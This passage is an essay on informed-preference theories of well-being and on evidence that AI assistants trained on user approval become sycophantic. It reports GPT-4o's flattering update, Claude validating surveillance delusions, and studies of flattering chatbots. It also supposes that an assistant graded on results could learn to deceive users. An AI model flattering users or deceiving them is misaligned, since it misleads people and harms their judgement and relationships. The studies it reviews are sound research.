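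Railton's wording answers the part about chocolate, because the informed self has to say what she would want in the actual person's place, and she knows that person would hate the pie. Empathy is harder to deal with, because the informed self might recommend tact out of a greater concern for the friends that she has since developed, in which case her advice isn't only about the woman's own good.

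Rosati also objects that a person may have ideals that conflict with her current motives, and that a full-information theory identifies her with those motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that her ideals are among her motives, so an informed self would take them into account. On this view, the novelist's informed self would consider her ideal of being someone who welcomes criticism, even though she usually chooses praise.

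Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests that the informed self shouldn't want the actual person to want something that it would be irrational for that person to want. What the informed self can reasonably recommend therefore depends on what information it could reliably pass on. A doctor can tell Lonnie in one sentence that he is dehydrated. An assistant can show the novelist where three readers stopped reading, but it can't pass on what another twenty years of writing would teach her. On Shemmer's view, that would limit which desires the novelist's informed self could reasonably want her to have.

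### Why correct anyone's desires?

David Enoch also questions whether desire theorists have any right to appeal to better information. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes his comparison with a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to make sure her watch's battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good for a person, it seems her actual desires can't be wrong about what is good for her. A theorist who corrects them seems to be using desires to detect a good that exists independently of them.

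Sobel replies by comparing information to the precautions in a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and change the order in which she tries them. These precautions help her taste each flavour as it is, without assuming that there is a flavour she ought to like. Information can do the same for desires. If a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the two of them are incompatible, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. No one can tell whether she wants the actual marriage until she knows what it would be like.

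Enoch rejects this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey disagrees with both sides, arguing that desire theories require some idealisation, though not the usual kind. Sobel's reply seems to me sufficient for cases like the marriage, in which a person is mistaken about the thing she wants. But it doesn't justify every improvement theorists have proposed. Faster thinking and stronger willpower, for example, do more than give someone an accurate picture of her options.

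Enoch's objection applies only to the constitutive claim. Anyone who treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person can accept the watch comparison, because correcting the person's false beliefs makes their preferences more reliable evidence, just as charging a watch's battery makes the watch more reliable.

### How much information is enough?

Roberto Fumagalli defends a less demanding form of the constitutive claim in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He distinguishes actual preferences, which people already have; informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and careful judgment; and ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He calls the ideal version untenable and defends the informed one. He also requires informed preferences to be reasonably consistent. For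 example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

This avoids the trouble with comparing every possible life, because a person needs only accurate information about the options in front of her. Norlin similarly argued that Rosati's arguments are a problem for theories that require a person to know everything about her options, but not for theories that require her to know what she reasonably can.

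The drawback is that someone has to decide how much information is enough. The novelist has read both sets of comments, so in one sense her taste for praise is already informed. She might change her mind if she knew how each set would affect her next draft, and change it again if she knew how the reviews of the finished book would affect her. Fumagalli thinks how much is enough can vary with the person and the choice. He accepts that reconstructing someone's informed preferences usually involves assumptions about what welfare is. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists indeterminacy among the main problems for views that base value on an idealised self.

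Fumagalli's central argument is that people tend to do better when they satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences than when they satisfy confused ones. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a euro for each swap and end up where she started, but three euros poorer. This is good reason to trust informed preferences more than uninformed ones. But it supports the claim that informed preferences are evidence of what is good for a person at least as well as the claim that her good consists in satisfying them, because her good could consist in something else that informed people are better at getting.

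### "True" preferences in economics

Welfare economists have a similar dispute. Because people's choices can depend on the wording of the options, some economists try to remove such biases and recover the underlying preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser inside a fallible person. They see no general reason to think such agents exist. If there is no such agent, removing the biases may leave no definite preference.

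Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to do without hidden preferences. In their method, as Fumagalli describes it, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. They use the term "ancillary conditions" for features of a situation that affect her choices but are irrelevant to her welfare. Suppose the novelist picks praise when she reads comments at night and criticism when she reads them in the morning. If the time of day is irrelevant to her welfare, her choices don't settle which is better for her.

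An observer can discount a choice if it rests on a demonstrable mistake about the options. For example, someone might turn down criticism because she thinks it is about an old draft, even though the page gives the correct date. If she would have chosen differently without that mistake, her choice needn't count. In his later work, Bernheim treats such a mistake as a conflict with information the person had, not as a departure from a hidden true preference.

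The method is much more cautious than a preference model. Given the novelist's ten choices, a preference model ranks praise higher. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, neither option is unambiguously better unless someone can show that the choices for one of them were mistakes. The method can also give a range instead of a single figure. If the novelist would pay between €20 and €50 for an editor's report, depending on how someone asks, the method gives that range. Bernheim concedes that the approach may not settle much when people's choices are very inconsistent.

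Fumagalli replies to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden that a theorist can describe informed preferences without supposing that a rational agent already holds them. He also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise their choices after learning that they were inconsistent. This gives some support to relying on informed preferences when people recognise their mistakes. The novelist's conflict is different, because she can know that she chooses differently at night and in the morning without knowing which choice to give up.

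### Modelling the error

A developer who wants to train an assistant on informed preferences has the economists' problem, because the labels come from Lonnie, not Lonnie-Plus. A preference model trained on the choices of many dehydrated travellers who crave milk would learn to score milk highly. To correct this, the developer needs a model of error, which describes how people's actual choices differ from those they would make with better information.

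Suppose the developer thinks that the immediate pleasure of reading praise raises its lead over criticism by some amount $b$. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{recorded}} = \Delta_{\text{informed}} + b.$$

The novelist's recorded lead for praise is 1.39. If $b$ is 0, her informed preference also favours praise by 1.39, but if $b$ is 2, it favours criticism by 0.61. Her clicks fit both assumptions equally well, for the same reason they fit many combinations of wants and biases.

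The developer could try to estimate $b$ by asking her to compare the same ten pairs again after a month of revision. If she picked praise three times, the new lead would be $\ln(3/7)\approx -0.85$, and $b$ would be about 2.23. Subtracting 2.23 from the lead for praise in other people's data would be wrong for Daniel, who still likes praise after a month because he isn't trying to become a better writer.

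The estimate also treats the novelist's later choices as the informed ones, but the month may have changed her in other ways, for instance by making her too anxious about the book to trust praise. Railton remarks that giving someone the information she needs to discover her interests may alter the desires one hoped to measure.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that it is especially hard to explain what an informed self would want for its own sake. In one example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If observers can't tell what an informed David would want, Zhuang thinks the theory may be circular. If they rely on his present love of music, his good depends on the desires he already has. If they say he would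 come to love music once fully informed, that gives him no reason if he feels nothing for it now.

The charge of circularity is weak, since a fact about what David would want could exist without anyone else knowing it. But Zhuang's case describes a developer's problem well. The developer can extrapolate from David's present tastes, which may leave out the things David would most enjoy discovering. Or he can rely on a general theory of what people come to love, but then the theory supplies much of what he hoped to learn from preference data.

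### Time, facts and endorsement on reflection

Developers can give people more information before they choose, even though they can't consult a better-informed version of them. For example, an annotator comparing two medical answers could see a doctor's comments on each. Developers could also test whether she understood the options by asking her a factual question with a checkable answer. Fumagalli mentions that economists use such questions, and also mentions eye-tracking data that show whether people looked at all the options.

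This gives a lot of influence to whoever selects the facts. A developer could move the novelist towards criticism by showing her only cases where it improved a book. Brandt's ban on prestige and evaluative language doesn't prevent that, because a one-sided selection can consist entirely of true, neutral statements.

Another method is to wait and then ask people whether they would make the same choice again. This would work well for Lonnie if he noticed that he felt worse after the milk, but badly if he blamed the local food. It is also slow when the outcome is a finished novel, and people who got bad advice from an assistant may stop using it before anyone asks them. Anyone collecting delayed ratings therefore needs to record who didn't answer and, if possible, what happened to them.

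Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude treats a person's reliance on the assistant as acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it herself. This test is better than counting how often people come back, because it allows for habits they would rather not have. If the novelist let Claude rewrite her chapters every evening, she might decide on reflection that she wanted to write the book herself, while Daniel might be delighted to have the help.

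The standard doesn't specify how long people should reflect or what they should know when they do. Lonnie could reflect all evening and still want milk, because people often can't detect dehydration by introspection. An assistant with that information would have to tell him he was dehydrated. It would also have to guess what each user would endorse, unless it asked, and a wrong guess would look the same as a right one in the training data until somebody checked.

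### Aspirations as the target

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose that developers align AI with people's aspirations instead of their aggregated preferences. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest assistants but tend to reward agreement in the moment. They consider it better to ask someone what she would prefer if one of her beliefs turned out to be false, but this still makes accuracy depend on her preferences.

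Kazeev and Phan would therefore make competence the objective and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. Within those limits, an assistant could adapt to people's different values. Where possible, developers would grade it by results, such as whether a business plan produced a business, rather than by the judgments of raters, who can be flattered. They also suggest training systems to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences.

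For the novelist, this would mean judging comments by whether they helped her finish a good book. But someone has to choose which result counts, and Kazeev and Phan leave that to the user. The woman with anorexia might make eating less her goal. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safety limits on harmful outputs, but setting those limits requires a view about what is bad for her, which can't be derived from her goal or the assistant's competence.

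Kazeev and Phan think their proposal is easier to apply than coherent extrapolated volition, because developers can already test for accuracy and competence, while nobody can yet work out what an improved humanity would want. Their proposal also differs from Yudkowsky's on lying. Unrealistic confidence can help people persist, so an assistant trained only on results might learn to deceive them for their own good. It might tell the novelist that her draft was nearly finished when it needed another year's work. If the lie kept her writing, even her fully informed self might want her to believe it. Kazeev and Phan would still forbid the lie and have the assistant find an honest way to encourage her.

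## What do studies find when approval is compared with how people fare?

In their case against training on approval, Kazeev and Phan assume that people reward agreement in the moment. Researchers have begun to test that assumption and check whether people who get agreeable answers end up better off. Much of this work is about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than the facts warrant.

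### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

For this version of GPT-4o, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the version based on the users' reactions, and later called that the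 wrong decision. In its first statement, which survives in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published no figures on how these users fared. It says the problem was that people in a short trial liked a version the company didn't want to give them once it understood what they were approving of.

### Half a million rated conversations

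Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They searched for cases in which the assistant might lead someone to form false beliefs, or to judge or act in ways that don't reflect her own values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences, much as Raibley does.

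| Kind of distortion | What happens | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up facts | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

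The percentages are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The rates also vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues flagged about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In the worst cases of reality distortion, Claude agreed with people who believed they were under surveillance, and they came back with more elaborate suspicions. In the moral cases, people asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted Claude's judgment. In the third kind, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and seem to have sent them unchanged. Some regretted it immediately, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

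The word "potential" matters because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. A person who sends a break-up message that Claude wrote may have said exactly what she meant. Other Claude models produced the ratings, since the researchers didn't read people's conversations without permission. On a validation set, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

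To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

When there were signs that a distortion had actually occurred, approval was still above average if the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average if she seemed to have made a moral judgement or taken an action against her own values. The second result partly reflects how such cases are identified, which is mainly by the user saying she regrets what happened, and people who have just said so are unlikely to click thumbs up. The difference is still informative, because people marked Claude down for harm they had noticed, while someone who believes a false story about her neighbours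 has no reason to complain. People with such false beliefs don't meet Hausman's condition that they have true beliefs about their options, so their approval is poor evidence of what is good for them.

The study can't establish that people prefer distortion itself. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who click the rating buttons may differ from people who don't, and someone who regrets a message a week later may never return to the chat to say so. Sharma and colleagues checked whether the subject of the conversation explained the pattern, and found the pattern across all subjects. They also mention that people may like to defer to others, which isn't always bad for them.

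### What a preference model does with such responses

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would encourage this behaviour in training. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could easily be disempowering, such as when a user asks what to do about a partner. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and another Claude model judged which responses were disempowering.

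The test uses best-of-$N$ sampling, which takes $N$ responses and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger $N$ gives the preference model more influence over the result. Suppose half of all responses to some prompt are disempowering. A preference model that always scored these responses lower than the others would pick one only if all $N$ were disempowering, which has a probability of $0.5^N$, or about one in four billion when $N$ is 32. A model that always scored them higher would almost always pick one at that $N$, and a model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would pick them half the time, however large $N$ was.

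The researchers compared a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, with these two extremes. As $N$ rose to 32, the share of disempowering responses did not change substantially. So the standard model didn't clearly favour these responses, as the users' ratings did, but it did little to reduce them. An assistant that already gives many such replies would probably keep giving them after being trained on this model's scores.

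The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result is little evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The judge was also unreliable. It sometimes classified two replies differently for no apparent reason, or because one added a phrase such as "but you know best" to otherwise identical advice. A preference model could also average near neutral while encouraging deference on some subjects and discouraging it on others.

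### A month with a friendlier AI

Researchers can't tell from ratings of past conversations how people would have fared with a different assistant. To find out, they have to assign assistants at random and follow people over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding a pattern to the model's internal activations at strengths from −1 to +1. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, with a chatbot that had or lacked memory of earlier conversations.

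In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Preference data usually comes from single conversations, so it would have captured the difference at its largest.

Mood followed a similar course. Over the month, people felt on average 2.53 points better after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one. But the benefit of relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.12 points per session, while that of relationship-avoiding versions fell by a statistically insignificant 0.04. If both trends were steady, the advantage shrank from roughly 3.3 points at the start to 1.8 at the end.

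Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The warmer versions made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large benefit or harm over four weeks in the general population, but not over several years or for people already in crisis.

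Meanwhile, participants became more attached. Those with warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Developers who treat frequent use as a sign of approval could therefore miss a decline in enjoyment.

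Emotional conversations had a similar result. People liked them more than conversations about policy at first, but after a month those who had discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who had discussed policy. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the researchers suggest that they missed a benefit rather than being harmed. The second comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

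### Does flattery leave people worse off?

Friendliness and flattery are separate faults, though they often occur together. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated flattery by giving the same model, GPT-4o, different instructions. One version affirmed whatever users thought, a neutral one presented several perspectives, and a third challenged users. In their longest study, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with one of these versions 12 times over three weeks or used none of them. The topics involved potentially unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic agreement might do harm.

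People who got the flattering version found it more helpful than the others, felt better after their conversations and felt better understood. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, though, and general mood did not differ between the versions.

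Whether these people were worse off depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist who looked only at their mood would find no harm. If satisfaction with one's relationships is part of a good life, they suffered a small loss, though the friendships themselves may not have got worse. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for those who used the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because they were comparing their friends with something that always seemed to understand them. The researchers had planned to examine social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating.

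In another of their experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and chose one to continue with. The flattering version was the most popular, and 54.6% chose it, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

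In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who briefly used a flattering model to discuss a conflict rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, but they were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. The flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of the reason. Stanford University (2026), summarizing the work after *Science* published it, adds that users became surer they were right and less empathetic.

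An apology may benefit the person who receives it more than the person who makes it, so unwillingness to apologise isn't by itself evidence that someone is worse off. It is evidence if they lose a friendship they value over the quarrel, but a survey taken straight after the conversation can't detect that loss.

A five-day trial at Google DeepMind found hints of the same harm without deliberate flattery. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day. One group's chatbot remembered previous conversations, another's had a summary of a survey they had filled in, and a third's knew nothing about them. Over the five days, all three groups came to find the chatbot more useful and competent, and felt closer to it. People whose chatbot remembered them or knew nothing about them became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances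 and experts for advice. The survey group didn't show the same drop for friends and experts. Personalisation made no difference to how much people regretted what they had shared or decided. Every group used an AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of thinking about one's relationships for five days.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows people for longer and reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This fits the trials but doesn't establish causation. People may turn to a companion app because their friendships are already fading.

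### When approval and benefit agree

Approval isn't always misleading. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Some advisers had access to personal details that the participants had provided.

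The better-informed adviser did better on some measures two to three weeks later. Of the people who used it, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose adviser lacked the details. Their well-being was also slightly higher, by 0.05 on the study's combined scale (interval 0.01 to 0.08). The two groups gave the value of the advice about the same average rating, but following the advice raised the rating by 1.09 points on a five-point scale when the adviser had the details and by 0.90 when it didn't. The share of people whose depression or anxiety got markedly worse was about the same in both groups. A developer would have picked the better-informed adviser whether judging by behaviour, average well-being or the ratings of people who had followed the advice.

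This is probably because personal details let the model suggest things that people could actually do. If so, the people who followed the advice approved of it more because it was better, whereas the flattering chatbots earned approval without giving better advice.

The agreement holds only between the two advisers. About three quarters of the people who received advice followed it, yet they were no better off at follow-up than people who had chatted about hobbies (difference in well-being −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). People in the hobby group who took up the chatbot's suggestions valued them just as much. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them, so following advice is weak evidence that it was good.

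### Would a better question help?

Developers might do better to ask people how helpful a response is than which response they like, but the evidence from two trials is mixed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 7.4 points higher for engagement, averaged over the month, but only 0.22 points higher for helpfulness, which is indistinguishable from zero. The helpfulness ratings matched the health questionnaires, and a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to make the chatbot warmer. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, participants also rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful. People can find agreement helpful, particularly when they have already made a decision.

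*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking, which favoured posts likely to get a reaction, with reverse chronological order. Twitter's ranking showed people more emotional and hostile political posts, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. When asked, users didn't prefer the political posts it selected.

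Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the angry and hostile material but may have increased the share of posts that people already agreed with. The audit compares two kinds of approval, engagement and stated preference. A further study would have to test whether people who got the posts they asked for were any better off.

### Scoring responses for flourishing

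Another approach leaves approval out and scores an AI's responses by how well they support a good life. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which does this with 1,229 questions on seven aspects of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

About 70% of the questions have a correct answer, and many of those questions come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy or world religions. The rest are requests for advice. Language models acting as experts judge the replies with a rubric of 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is actionable. Each answer on the rubric adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the benchmark converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

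Every aspect of life gets three scores. $O$ is the percentage of factual questions answered correctly, $S$ is the average rating for advice on that aspect, and $T$ is the average rating, on the same aspect, for relevant answers to questions about something else. If a reply about retirement savings suggests talking to one's family, for example, it also earns a score for relationships. The benchmark combines the three with a geometric mean:

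$$\text{score} = (O \times S \times T)^{1/3}.$$

A geometric mean combines the scores within each aspect, so a low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25 for faith. The geometric mean of these is 43, while their ordinary average is 47. A second geometric mean combines the seven aspect scores into an overall score.

Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best, o3, scored 72 overall, and none reached 90, a target they admit is somewhat arbitrary. On average the models did best on finances, at 81, and worst on faith, at 35. The low faith scores partly reflect a decision to count faith as part of a good life. The benchmark takes most of its list of aspects from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who treats religious community as a path to flourishing and not as one of its main components. Hilliard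 and colleagues added faith as a seventh aspect. An atheist could reasonably prefer pension advice that scores low on faith.

The benchmark's results give reason to doubt its ratings of advice. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, answered 23% of the factual health questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would achieve. Yet its health advice scored 88, slightly above the average for all the models and close to o3's 92. The judges seem to have rewarded advice for sounding caring and practical, much as a flattered user might.

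Even perfect judges would see only the text of a reply. They could use a rubric to establish that it is accurate, kind and practical, but not whether anyone acted on it or whether it suited the person who asked. "Talk to your family about it" is good advice for many people but dangerous for someone with a violent husband. Luettgau and colleagues also checked the advice in their trial for safety and found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages might have been harmful, yet the advice did people no more good than a chat about hobbies.

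Rubrics can also conflict. The Flourishing AI Benchmark gives the lowest score to a reply that is useless because it defers or doesn't answer. Sharma and colleagues counted a reply as empowering if it sent a moral question back to the user's own values. The same reply could do badly on one rubric and well on the other, and only a study of the people who received it could help decide which rubric was right. Rubrics are still an easy way to catch bad advice before anyone reads it, and Hilliard and colleagues describe theirs as a starting point.

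### A test with three comparisons

A more direct test would compare a preference model's ranking with what people choose immediately, what they endorse a month later and how they are faring at that point. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this might work.

Suppose 1,000 writers agree to get a month of comments from an AI assistant. Each reads samples of praise and criticism and picks the kind she prefers. The preference model scores praise higher. Whatever the writers picked, a coin toss then assigns 500 of them to receive praise and 500 to receive criticism. If they simply received the kind they picked, confident writers might get criticism more often and also have better months for other reasons.

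After a month, the researchers ask each writer whether she wants the same kind of comments again, and they count no reply as a no. They also give her a well-being questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Praise (ranked higher) | Criticism (ranked lower) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at the start | 72% | 28% | 44 points |
| Wants the same kind after a month | 52% | 62% | −10 points |
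| Average well-being after a month | 64.0 | 64.6 | −0.6 points |

The first comparison tests whether the model has learned to predict choices. The model has the order right, and if it scores praise higher by $\ln(72/28)\approx0.94$, it has the proportions right too. If the writers had split evenly, the model or its training data would be at fault, perhaps because annotators like praise of other people's chapters more than writers like praise of their own. Correctly predicting what the writers choose is not evidence that praise is good for them.

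The second comparison tests whether the writers still favour those choices after experience. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −16 to −4 points, so the writers' later views favour criticism and the model's ranking is the wrong way round. More data on immediate choices wouldn't fix this, since the model already predicts them well. Developers would have to collect and train on the later answers, though a month of either treatment may have changed what the writers want.

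The average could also hide two groups. Suppose that 600 of the writers said at the start that they wanted to improve, and 400 said they wrote for pleasure, like Daniel. Half of each group got praise and the other half got criticism. Among those who wanted to improve, 40% of the praised writers and 70% of the criticised ones want the same kind of feedback again. Among those who write for pleasure, 70% of the praised writers and 50% of the criticised ones do. These figures add up to the totals in the table. An assistant that switched everyone to criticism would be making the original mistake in reverse. Asking each writer one question about their aims would do more to prevent this than a better average.

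The third comparison is the closest to what a developer wants to know, and the hardest to make. If well-being scores have a standard deviation of 15, the interval runs from about −2.5 to 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with a small benefit from either kind of comment. A study would need about 4,400 writers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size that Kirk and colleagues found between emotional and political conversations. Adjusting for each writer's well-being at the start would reduce that number. A month is also too short to measure whether the comments help writers finish better books.

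The choice of questionnaire matters as much as the number of people. A mood scale measures roughly what a hedonist cares about, while a life-satisfaction scale is closer to the view of Tiberius and Plakias. If criticism lowered the writers' mood but they still wanted more of it, a larger sample would only make that conflict more certain. Researchers should therefore decide before the trial which measure matters most, and publish the others alongside it.

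Another group should get no comments, because comparing praise with criticism can't show whether either is better than none. If the writers in that group averaged 68 on the well-being scale, both kinds of comment would have made people's month worse, and the preference model would have been ranking two harmful options.
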